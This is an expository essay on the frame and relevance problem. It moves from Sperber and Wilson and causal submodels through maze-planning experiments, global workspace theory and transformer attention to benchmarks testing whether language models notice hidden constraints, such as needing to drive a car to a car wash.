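Chiappe and Kukla argued in *Context selection and the frame problem* that relevance theory does not solve Fodor's problem. Sperber and Wilson agreed in their 1996 reply, but doubted that the problem was sensible. Fodor assumed that rational people use all the relevant evidence they have. Sperber and Wilson imagine someone choosing a dinner for Granny. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so the cook decides to make osso bucco, without recalling her remark that you can't find good veal any more. The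 choice is reasonable even though the cook overlooked relevant evidence. If rationality required using all the available evidence, the cook might also have to consult libraries.

They then explain how a mind could make good guesses about what is relevant without knowing beforehand. It starts with whatever is easiest to notice and interprets it using whatever comes to mind most easily. This would fail if what was noticeable had nothing to do with what mattered. But evolution and learning have led people to pay more attention to sudden noises than to constant ones, and to their own children than to other people's. Seeing a snake also brings beliefs about snakes to mind.

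Several lines of thought usually compete for attention, and the mind has to decide when to stop pursuing each one. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it puts more effort into lines whose results are increasing and, after a grace period, less into those whose results are declining. It doesn't have to calculate the value of each line, just as a walker in fog can climb a hill by feeling which way the ground rises.

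The main difficulty is that nobody knows what effect a fact will have until they have processed it. R1 would have had to think about the bomb to discover how much it mattered. The fog-bound walker's method also abandons any line of thought whose results come late, such as one that leads from goldenrod to the outcome of a horse race. Sperber and Wilson admit that a mind using this method would continue some useless thoughts too long and drop some promising ones too early.

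Sperber and Wilson also rely on memory to keep useful things close together, but they have no theory of how memory does this. Chiappe and Kukla objected that without such a theory, Sperber and Wilson can assume whatever arrangement of memory fits their predictions. They reply that psychologists can test such assumptions independently, for example by checking whether one idea makes another come to mind faster.

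### The causal frame problem

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, state the trade-off between accuracy and effort mathematically. They assume that a person's knowledge of causes forms a huge network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The causal frame problem is how to choose a small part of this network, or submodel, for answering a particular question. The best submodel P* minimizes

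KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)

P is the full model. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits of information about the answer lost by using P* instead of P. The second term is the penalty for using P*, such as a fixed amount for each variable.

In one of their examples, you see Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, in which case she has both. Or she may have lost her usual gloves and be wearing these instead. Suppose each cause has a probability of 0.5 and always produces its effects, and the gloves and the bicycle each have a 0.05 probability of appearing without a cause.

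| After seeing the gloves | Full model | Submodel without the lost gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Mary is going cycling | 0.5 / 0.7625 = 0.656 | 0.5 / 0.525 = 0.952 |
| Probability that she has her bicycle | 0.673 | 0.955 |

The submodel makes you far too confident, and the loss is 0.594 bits. Considering the lost gloves is therefore worthwhile only if the effort it takes, measured in bits, is less than that. This is an extreme case. Icard and Goodman found an average loss of only 0.060 bits across more than seven million combinations of probabilities.

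Whether the overconfidence matters depends on the decision. If you only have to guess whether Mary has her bicycle, you should say yes under either model. But if you can risk £4 to win £1 by betting that she has it, you should accept the bet at a probability of 0.955 and refuse it at 0.673.

Psychologists have found that people ignore alternative causes, more so when predicting an effect from a cause than when inferring a cause from its effect. Icard and Goodman calculate that ignoring them loses less information on average in prediction, so people seem to leave things out where it does less harm. But if people guess by imagining a single outcome at random, the average harm is greater in prediction. People also ignore alternatives in some cases where this leads to serious mistakes. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may choose how much to consider for a whole type of problem rather than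 for each case.

Their formula requires the full model's answer, which the submodel was supposed to make unnecessary. They acknowledge this, calling their analysis a "god's eye" view that leaves open how the mind selects the right submodel.

### Which obstacles people notice

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people's simplifications are close to the best ones. They call a simplified model of a task a construal, and define the value of a construal c as

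VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the world contained only what the construal includes, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world. C(c) is the number of things the construal includes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies this to driving. A driver who considers only the car being overtaken may crash into another car in the passing lane, so a construal that includes both cars has a higher value.

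In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula included. But they may have just remembered the obstacles they passed. In this experiment, an obstacle's distance from the person's route explained more of the ratings than the formula did.

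Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. An obstacle can do this by blocking a route that would otherwise be shorter. The obstacles disappeared at the first move, so people had to plan beforehand. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in the formula's prediction. In these mazes, the formula explained people's memory better than distance did.

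Ho and colleagues had other participants look at the same mazes while doing an unrelated task, or follow a trail of markers along someone else's route. After accounting for these groups' answers, they found that the formula still helped explain what the planners remembered. In two further experiments, they hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it, and participants tended to uncover the obstacles that the formula included.

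This is good evidence that planning affects what people notice, but it doesn't show how they choose a construal. To calculate the predictions, Ho and colleagues planned with every possible set of obstacles, which is easy for a computer because seven obstacles allow only 128 sets. They did not propose that people do the same.

### Building the model while planning

Chen and colleagues propose that people build a construal as they plan, without ever comparing it to others. Their "just-in-time" program starts with only the dot, the goal and the walls at the centre of the maze. It plans a route, follows the route in simulation and checks the scene just ahead before each step. If an obstacle is in the way, the program adds it to the construal and plans a new route. It also gradually drops obstacles that it hasn't used for a while.

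They compared this program with Ho and colleagues' model on the maze data. They also ran their own experiments, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles and then had to remember where the obstacles were. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did:

| What people did | Just-in-time program | Ho and colleagues' model |
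|---|---|---|
| Remembered obstacles in the four special mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered obstacles in the original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered obstacles in the four special mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembered obstacles in the first ball experiment | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered obstacles in the second ball experiment | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The second ball experiment contained two unusual kinds of obstacle. The ball was certain to hit the first kind, but would land in the same one of five buckets without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting the second kind, but they would change where it landed. Ho and colleagues' model includes only obstacles that affect the result, yet people better remembered the first kind, which didn't. In this task, people seem to consider whatever comes up as they imagine the ball falling, even if it doesn't affect their answer.

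Chen and colleagues also compared different methods on 40 randomly generated mazes. The just-in-time program usually gave the best balance between the length of the route, the amount of calculation and the number of objects to keep in mind. But when calculation was penalized heavily and keeping objects in mind was penalized lightly, it was better to include everything from the start.

Checking just ahead works well in these tasks because an obstacle matters only if something runs into it, everything is in plain view, the scenes stay still, and people are told which object to follow. Without such help, a program that checked only for collisions would have failed Dennett's robot, because the bomb was on the wagon and not in its way. Likewise, a bettor imagining a race could look along the track and see the goldenrod but find nothing in the horse's path.

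### Letting a language model suggest the variables

To connect goldenrod with a jockey, the bettor needs background knowledge that can't be observed at the track. Wong, Collins and colleagues propose in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) that people retrieve such knowledge by association and use it to build a small model for the question at hand. Their system uses a language model to retrieve the knowledge and a probabilistic program, which calculates with uncertain quantities, to reason with it.

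Suppose the system reads about a canoe-racing tournament and has to estimate how strong each athlete is. It works in four steps:

1. The language model translates the results and the questions into code.
2. It describes other variables that may matter, such as effort, and how they affect one another.
3. It writes a program containing these variables and their probabilities.
4. The computer runs the program many times, keeps the simulated tournaments that match the real results, and reads the answers from those.

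At several steps, the language model writes more than one version and scores them, and the system keeps the best.

Wong and colleagues tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, the stories explained how the variables were related, and 78 people judged the athletes. In the second, 80 people had to work out most of these relations themselves. In the third, 20 people invented new details, such as an energy drink or a pulled shoulder muscle, and another 20 judged the resulting stories.

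The system's average judgements agreed with people's about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. Overall, they were closer to people's than the judgements the same language model made alone, even when it reasoned in words first. The advantage was largest with the invented details. The language model alone tended to overreact to surprises, for example by concluding from one defeat that a fast athlete was no faster than a slow one. In the biathlon stories, however, the model alone did about as well as the full system.

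The third experiment is the closest to the relevance problem, but its stories mentioned the energy drink and the shoulder, so the system had to work out how these details mattered but did not have to think of them unprompted. The system also struggled with injuries that affected only later matches until the researchers added an example of how to represent the order of events. The comparison measured how humanlike the answers were, not how accurate they were, and it used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024. Wong and colleagues expected stronger models to do better both alone and as part of the system.

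### Whether choosing requires a prior choice

All these methods start with an unchecked selection. Sperber and Wilson's starts with what is easy to notice, Chen and colleagues' with what is just ahead, and Wong and colleagues' with what a language model suggests. If a system had to justify its selection by estimating whether another would be better, the estimate would also take effort, so the system would have to decide whether to make it, and so on. This is the regress of selection again, except that each decision now takes effort.

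The regress ends if the system can act on a guess that takes little computation, without justifying it each time. The guess can still be good if evolution, experience or training has shaped it, because the system then reuses much of what was learned earlier about what matters. This also answers part of Fodor's complaint about shortcuts, because past successes and failures can narrow the facts the system considers to a useful set without anyone judging where to draw the boundary.

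However, the guess may be wrong when the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the tea-making robot learned to pour without looking in a kitchen where cracked cups were too rare to be worth checking for. If it moves to a kitchen where one cup in ten is cracked, its habit loses 2.1 points per cup, given the earlier scores and a 0.5-point penalty for looking. The robot can correct the habit after a few spills, but R1 could not learn from its mistake because the bomb destroyed it.

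A system could limit the damage by thinking harder whenever something seems wrong. Icard and Goodman cite evidence that people add a new cause to their model when they meet an apparent contradiction. A contradiction can prompt more thought even if the system never decided to look for one. But the goldenrod contradicts nothing the bettor believes, so it would not prompt the bettor to think harder before the race.

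Chen and colleagues likewise note that learned estimates of what is worth considering don't transfer easily to new tasks. Sperber and Wilson accept that a mind working this way would almost never make a scientific discovery, but reply that individual people almost never make one either.

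## Attention as a way of selecting what matters

A system could make thousands of guesses about what matters at the same time and act on the strongest. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, propose that the brain does this. Baars had developed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain consciousness. According to *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), the theory starts from the idea that the mind relies on specialised processes that work largely in isolation, much like Fodor's modules. These processes compete for access to a shared "workspace", and whatever enters it goes out to all the other processes.

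Shanahan and Baars think Fodor's pessimism comes from picturing a single central process that checks one possibility at a time. Shown an inkblot, it would check whether the blot looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached an elephant. In their model, separate processes check for elephants, faces and butterflies in parallel, all the time. If the blot does look like an elephant, the elephant process produces a strong signal and wins access to the workspace. Adding a million other processes would not make the elephant take longer to find.

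They consider the design of Dennett's R2D1 absurd for the same reason, since the robot goes through a long list of implications one by one. A robot built their way could have a process that responds whenever something dangerous is attached to an object the robot is about to move. The bomb would trigger this process, so the planner would not have to search for the bomb.

Shanahan and Baars support this with MAC/FAC, a computer model of how people find analogies in memory. Its first stage compares the current situation with every memory using a quick, crude test. Its second stage compares the few best candidates carefully. With enough hardware to make all the comparisons at once, adding memories does not slow the search. This is a good answer to the computational question of how a system can finish in time.

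Schneider, in *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, also favours a global workspace, and argues against Fodor's conclusion that such thinking is probably not computation. A chess program can't examine every possible future of the game, so it needs shortcuts to find the moves worth considering. Since a computer program can have this relevance problem, a huge number of possibilities doesn't rule out computation. But nothing outside the board matters in chess, so the example doesn't show how a program could cope when anything might matter.

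### How a specialist judges

Shanahan and Baars say much less about what makes the winning information the right information. In a footnote, they suggest that each process could score its own relevance and that the highest score could win. They don't explain how a process would calculate its score, but a solution to the relevance problem has to explain that judgement.

The blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) shows why this matters. Suppose the robot has a process for noticing that the bomb is coming too. If it also has processes for everything else that might matter, one will signal that the wheels turn fewer times than the room has walls, and thousands of others will signal equally useless truths. The robot could miss the warning about the bomb among all these signals. Keeping only the relevant processes, or listening only to the relevant signals, would require the same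 judgement of relevance that the processes were supposed to make.

Lloyd Rice, a reader of the post, replied that a person might need only several thousand such processes, because they would cover what that person has experienced, not everything logically possible. Having fewer processes would reduce the noise, but each would still need a way to score its own importance.

In one brain-imaging experiment that Shanahan and Baars cite, words that people did not consciously see activated only the visual areas for words. When people consciously saw the same words, areas further forward in the brain were also activated. This fits the idea that conscious information reaches the whole system, but it doesn't show that the information that gets through is usually what matters.

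### How attention works in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which a mechanism called attention calculates such scores. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. Suppose it has read "The cup on the tray is cracked, so it" and has to predict the next word. To process "it", attention combines information from the earlier tokens in five steps:

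1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of trained numbers, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query and keys determine how much each token counts, and the values are what the tokens contribute.
2. It takes the dot product of the query for "it" and the key of each token, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.
3. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key. This keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are long.
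4. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

With a query q, keys k, values v and d entries in each key, the calculation is

s_j = q · k_j / √d

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

output = Σ_j w_j v_j

To keep the numbers small, suppose there are only three earlier tokens and four entries in each key. If the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "cup" is (1, 1, 1, 1), their dot product is 4. A key of (1, 1, 0, 0) for "tray" gives 2, and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "so" gives 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Values are vectors too, but the table follows just one entry of each:

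| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
| tray | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| so | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 7.63 |

The network adds the output to its representation of "it", which now contains a good deal of information about the cup and a little about the tray.

One such calculation is called a head, and each layer of a transformer has many heads with different trained numbers. One head can connect "it" with "cup" while another connects "it" with "cracked". In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied several small models, including GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in total. Earlier researchers they cite found that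 heads specialise in different tasks, but that a network can work without most of them.

Stacking layers lets the network find facts that matter only in combination. In a text about a horse race, an early layer could add a jockey's allergy to the representation of the jockey. A later layer would calculate its queries and keys from the updated representations, so it could give goldenrod a high score because of the allergy. The score of one fact can therefore depend on other facts, as Fodor said relevance does.

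However, attention scores every earlier token, and softmax never gives any of them a weight of exactly zero, so attention doesn't ignore things in the way Dennett wanted. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head makes about half a million comparisons. Like R2D1, the network processes everything it is given, but each comparison is a short calculation and the hardware does many at once.

### Where the scores come from

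Before training, the tables that produce the queries and keys contain random numbers, so the scores are meaningless. During training, the network predicts the next token of a text, and the training program then adjusts every number in the network slightly to make the correct token more probable.

A small increase in a token's score changes the output by w_j(v_j − output) times the increase. In the example, the multiplier for "cup" is 0.67 × (10 − 7.63), or about 1.6. For "tray" it is about −0.9, and for "so" about −0.7. If a larger output would have made the correct word "leaks" more probable, the training program will adjust the tables to raise the score for "cup" and lower the other two, without anyone having to specify that the cup matters.

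Developers then train the model further. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, they reward correct answers. They also ask people which of two replies is better and reward the kind people prefer. These rewards change the scores in the same indirect way, so the model comes to give more weight to whatever helps it earn rewards.

### Learned selection and the presupposition objection

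Attention shows how a trained network can avoid Dreyfus's regress of frames. A transformer calculates attention scores using only the vectors it already has, with no separate step for identifying the context. The context affects the scores because earlier layers have mixed it into those vectors.

Attention also avoids a circular definition because its formula contains only numbers. A designer doesn't have to choose the candidates in advance either, although the model can score only the text it receives.

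The obvious reply is that the judgement of relevance came earlier, from the training data and the rewards. People wrote the training text, and they usually mention things because they matter. Stories about tea, for example, rarely give the room temperature unless someone is cold. A model that learns to predict such text picks up millions of people's judgements of relevance without having to make the original judgements itself. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) adds that these models remain limited to their training data, and calls this the "prediction frame problem", after the frame problem in symbolic AI.

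The rejoinder is right that a model learns much of how to judge relevance from people, so a transformer's success doesn't explain how people came to judge relevance in the first place. But this doesn't show that a model can't select relevant facts itself, just as learning to cook from others doesn't mean that a cook lacks skill.

The rejoinder is also weaker when models are trained on checkable tasks. Developers who reward a model for writing a working program supply the goal, but the model has to discover through trial and error which lines of code and which facts bear on it. Choosing a goal is a much smaller contribution than judging what is relevant to it. A fixed training set also doesn't confine a model to old facts, since the model can use a newer document if someone includes it in the input.

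Attention scores depend on what a model learned in training, so they may not suit an unfamiliar situation. A language model may therefore follow a familiar pattern when an unusual detail should have changed its answer.

### An attention weight is not relevance to a goal

The weights in the example, 0.67 for the cup and 0.09 for "so", specify only how one head mixes values at one step. They can differ from relevance to the user's goal in several ways.

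A large weight may have little effect. If the value for "cup" were zero, this entry of the output would contain nothing from "cup" even at a weight of 0.67. Transformers also tend to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In one of the models that Dangal and Shakya tested, the average weight on a token 100 places back was more than three times as high as on a token five places back, because the token 100 places back was sometimes at the start of the text. They therefore excluded that distance from their analysis.

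At other distances, average attention falls steeply as tokens get further apart. In GPT-2, a token 50 places back got about 90 per cent less weight than one five places back. But a bomb mentioned 50 words before the wagon is just as dangerous as one mentioned five words before it.

A relevant fact may also have no attention weight at all, because the weights cover only what is in the text. Suppose the text says that the bomb is on the wagon but doesn't say that things on a wagon move with it. The model has to supply that fact from its training. Dangal and Shakya cite earlier research that located such stored facts mainly in the parts of the network that process each token separately, between the attention steps.

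### Whether the weights explain the answers

Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often do not meaningfully explain a model's predictions. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), one of their main arguments was that very different weights can lead to equivalent predictions. In the three-token example, weights of 0.763 for "cup", 0 for "tray" and 0.237 for "so" also give an output of 7.63, although "tray" no longer contributes anything.

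Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can still be useful as one explanation, even if they aren't the only one. If two routes lead to the library, you can correctly say which one you took even though you could have taken the other. But if many sets of weights would have given the same answer, we learn little from the particular weights about what the answer depended on.

A better test is to change something and see whether the answer changes. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest attention scores. This can show whether those sentences mattered to the prediction, but not whether their attention scores were the reason, since removing a sentence removes everything else about it too.

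Dangal and Shakya changed the attention itself. They had evidence that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help some models keep track of earlier text. At 16 of the 21 distances they tried, replacing prepositions harmed the predictions of the model OPT-1.3B more than replacing other words did. Inserting commas between clauses improved predictions. If such tokens help because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should help more.

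So they added a fixed bonus to these tokens' scores before the softmax step. In the two models for which they give figures, the largest bonus raised the tokens' average weight by 16 and 24 per cent. Yet GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B performed no better. The effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out, and LLaMA-3.2-3B may have become slightly worse, though they ran that test only twice. They conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that these tokens help through the information the network has built up in their vectors.

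The experiment is good evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the bonus applied equally to every head in every layer and may have disrupted some while helping others. The experiment also measured the increase in attention only at short distances, while some of the missing benefits were at long ones. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

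Some software saves memory by discarding the tokens of a long text that have received little attention so far. This is safe only if past attention predicts future importance. A passing remark about goldenrod would probably get little attention until the text mentioned the jockey's allergy, and by then the software might have discarded the remark.

### Deciding what matters outside the network

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3Con, a system that finds the relevant parts of a large collection of documents without relying on attention alone. It uses two principles from Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. The first is that relevance depends on the task. The second is that relevance can change as one learns more, so a system should return to what it has already read.

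Their example is Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and other documents by different characters. They split it into 46 documents and asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and while he was there, and who they were. They counted 13, including all nine people on the ship *Demeter*. In the last entry of the ship's log, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm. Neither document alone establishes that the captain died.

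R3Con works in three phases:

1. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the task. It then does this again with the first summaries of all the *other* documents in view, so that it can reinterpret each document without being influenced by its own earlier summary.
2. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with names, causes and evidence, and goes back to the original documents to fill it in.
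3. An agent that can write and run code uses the summaries and the structured records to answer the question.

In the second round, the summary of the newspaper report identifies the corpse as the captain. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine other methods failed. One of them read the documents in order and kept a running memory, but it dropped the deaths on the ship before it reached the evidence that Dracula had been on board. The researchers also gave the whole novel to the language model that R3Con used. The model counted only seven deaths on the ship, even though attention could connect any word with any earlier one.

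Theologitis and colleagues then compared the methods on two benchmarks. CorpusQA has questions about hundreds of documents at a time, and Loong has questions about academic papers, financial reports and legal cases. They also removed parts of R3Con to see what each contributed:

| Method | Correct on CorpusQA | Correct on Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the summaries | 52.6% | 24.0% |
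| R3Con without the structured records | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of the nine other methods | 50.8% | 29.0% |

R3Con's overall improvements are large, although it only tied with the best alternative on Loong's legal cases. On the CorpusQA documents, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got 70 per cent right using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. That is too close to R3Con's score to call either better, but Claude Code cost $1,625 compared with R3Con's $439.

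These results support the first principle better than the second. Removing the summaries, which depend on the task, hurt performance the most. But R3Con did about as well with one round of summaries as with two, and in the first round the model reads each document without any information from the others. Returning to the documents may still help, because the second phase also rereads each one alongside all the summaries. The comparison doesn't separate any benefit of rereading from the benefit of organising the information.

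R3Con also doesn't explain how a system recognizes relevance. It instructs the language model to keep whatever is relevant to the task, which the model can do only because of its training. R3Con's success is therefore not much evidence for Vervaeke's account of how relevance arises. Theologitis and colleagues cite a paper on that account by Jaeger and colleagues, who deny that any algorithm could fully capture the process. R3Con does have a practical advantage, because people can read its summaries to see what it kept, which is hard to do with attention weights, but the reason the model kept it is still hidden in the model's trained weights.

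The system also has to read every document for each new question, which is practical for a few hundred documents but not for the whole web. Theologitis and colleagues suggest that a later version could discard documents that seem irrelevant after an early round. This risks losing a document whose relevance depends on another. In *Dracula*, for example, a newspaper interview with a zookeeper about an escaped wolf helps to identify a victim only because, in another document, a wolf breaks through a window and frightens a woman with a weak heart to death.

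## What language models notice, miss and over-apply

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question has a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines the right action. Working it out requires no special knowledge, but the short distance suggests the opposite answer.

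Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model answered ten times, choosing "walk" or "drive" and giving a reason. Five models chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. Another company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Only seven models did better. People may not think very hard when answering a survey, so the figure probably understates their ability, but it's still a good reason not to compare models with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes.

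Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. The answer from Perplexity's Sonar Pro was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

### Why "drive" proves little

A model could also answer "drive" without considering where the car is, because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question about whether to walk or drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the question so that the car no longer needs to be at the car wash. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, walking is better. A model that took the car into account will switch to "walk", while one that always prefers driving will not. Dennett's test with the midnight snack works the same way.

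Li and colleagues measure this with selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability that the model chooses the action the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies. p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the constraint. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always gives the same answer has a selectivity of 0, whether that answer is "drive" (1 − 1) or "walk" (0 − 0).

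Suppose two models answer both versions of the car wash question seven times each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Drive" when the user wants to wash the car | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| "Drive" when the user wants a gift card | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Accuracy on the washing question alone | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on both questions | 9/14 = 0.64 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Selectivity | 1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29 | 0.71 − 0 = 0.71 |

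Model A looks better if we ask only about washing the car, but the purpose of the trip has much more effect on model B's answers. Accuracy across both questions equals (1 + S)/2. The washing question alone therefore overstates a model's ability when the model wrongly applies the constraint more often than it misses it. The overstatement is half the difference between these two error rates. For model A, this is (0.71 − 0)/2, or about 0.36, which is the difference between its accuracy on the washing question (1.00) and on both questions (0.64).

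### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues first used this idea on seven open models, whose developers publish the trained values, so that researchers can calculate exact probabilities. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score at each one:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. A model that fully respected the constraint would prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. For comparison, they asked about a trip to get coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

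At the 100 metres of the main question, six of the seven models preferred walking however Li and colleagues phrased it. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table compares it with Qwen3-32B, one of the six:

| Model and trip | Score at 10 metres | Approximate odds | Shortest distance at which it preferred driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, coffee | +8.4 | 4,400 to 1 for walking | 5 km |
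| Qwen3-32B, car wash | +4.9 | 130 to 1 for walking | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B, coffee | +0.9 | 2.5 to 1 for walking | 500 m |
| GPT-OSS-120B, car wash | −2.1 | 8 to 1 for driving | 10 m |

In the car wash question, the purpose of the trip cut Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing walking by a factor of about 33, but those odds started so high that the model still favored walking. Of the four abilities (noticing, ignoring, weighting and stopping), the failure looks more like one of weighting than of noticing, which the question seems to test. The need for the car affected the model's answer, but the short distance affected it more.

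GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer largely because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. In all seven models, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it. Six models were at fault because a short enough distance could outweigh the need for the car. The similar fall in scores is not itself a fault, since a distance of ten kilometres is a good reason to drive to a car wash, in addition to needing the car there.

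These scores describe the answer a model would give before any written reasoning, which can differ from its answer in ordinary use. When Opper asked GPT-OSS-120B to choose and give a reason, the model chose driving in only one of ten runs.

Li and colleagues ran similar tests with other constraints, and the models did better. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose the right shop at every price. So a constraint can determine the answer even when the model's preference still varies with the price.

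### One hundred minimal pairs

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and tested 14 models on them. The hidden constraints in the prompts were of five kinds: something had to be present, the means had to be able to do the job, a precondition had to hold, the business had to offer the service, or the user had to be able to complete a required step or meet a required time. On average, the models correctly answered 84 per cent of the prompts that had a hidden constraint. For 19 situations written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 per cent as the misleading detail became less prominent.

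This test also included versions without the constraint, on which average accuracy was only 74 per cent. But these versions changed too many other details. In one pair, the user wants to wash the car before a road trip in one version and buy a gift card for a friend's birthday in the other. A different answer could be a response to any of these changes.

Li and colleagues therefore built a second test from 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, they replaced the word "couch" with "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch. The two versions of a pair never differed in length by more than two words. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the best action each time and the change reversed their choice. Ten models then answered every version seven times:

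| Model | Chose the constraint's action when it applied | Chose the same action when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
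| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human figure is inflated, however, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which these same raters largely agreed. Opper's survey suggests that people answering quickly would do worse.

The scores are for the model versions available in July 2026. They show how widespread the errors were then, but may not describe the best models now, because developers have since released stronger ones.

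### The constraints that models miss

The models' misses were concentrated in one group of constraints, those that require something to be present:

| Constraint | Example | Correct when it applied, 500-prompt test | Correct when it applied, minimal pairs | Applied needlessly, minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 62% | 73% | 19% |
| Capability | A person cannot carry a sofa | 91% | 92% | 21% |
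| Validity | A car with a flat tyre cannot be driven | 93% | 99.5% | 22% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 84% | 99.6% | 21% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 82% | 99.7% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered every presence question in the minimal pairs correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent right and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent. When the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, models on average recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

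It isn't clear why presence is so hard. One possible reason is that these questions often mention a short distance, and in the 500-prompt test nearness misled the models more than low prices, time savings or suggestive names did. Another may be that people write a lot about walking short distances but probably very little about needing to take the car to the car wash, because that is too obvious to mention.

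### Constraints that do not apply

All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. For example, they would choose the action suited to a couch when the user had only a lamp. In the minimal pairs, they made this error in 12 to 39 per cent of answers where the constraint was absent, compared with 10 per cent for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first, with a perfect score, if only the questions with the constraint had counted, but it ranks fourth under paired scoring.

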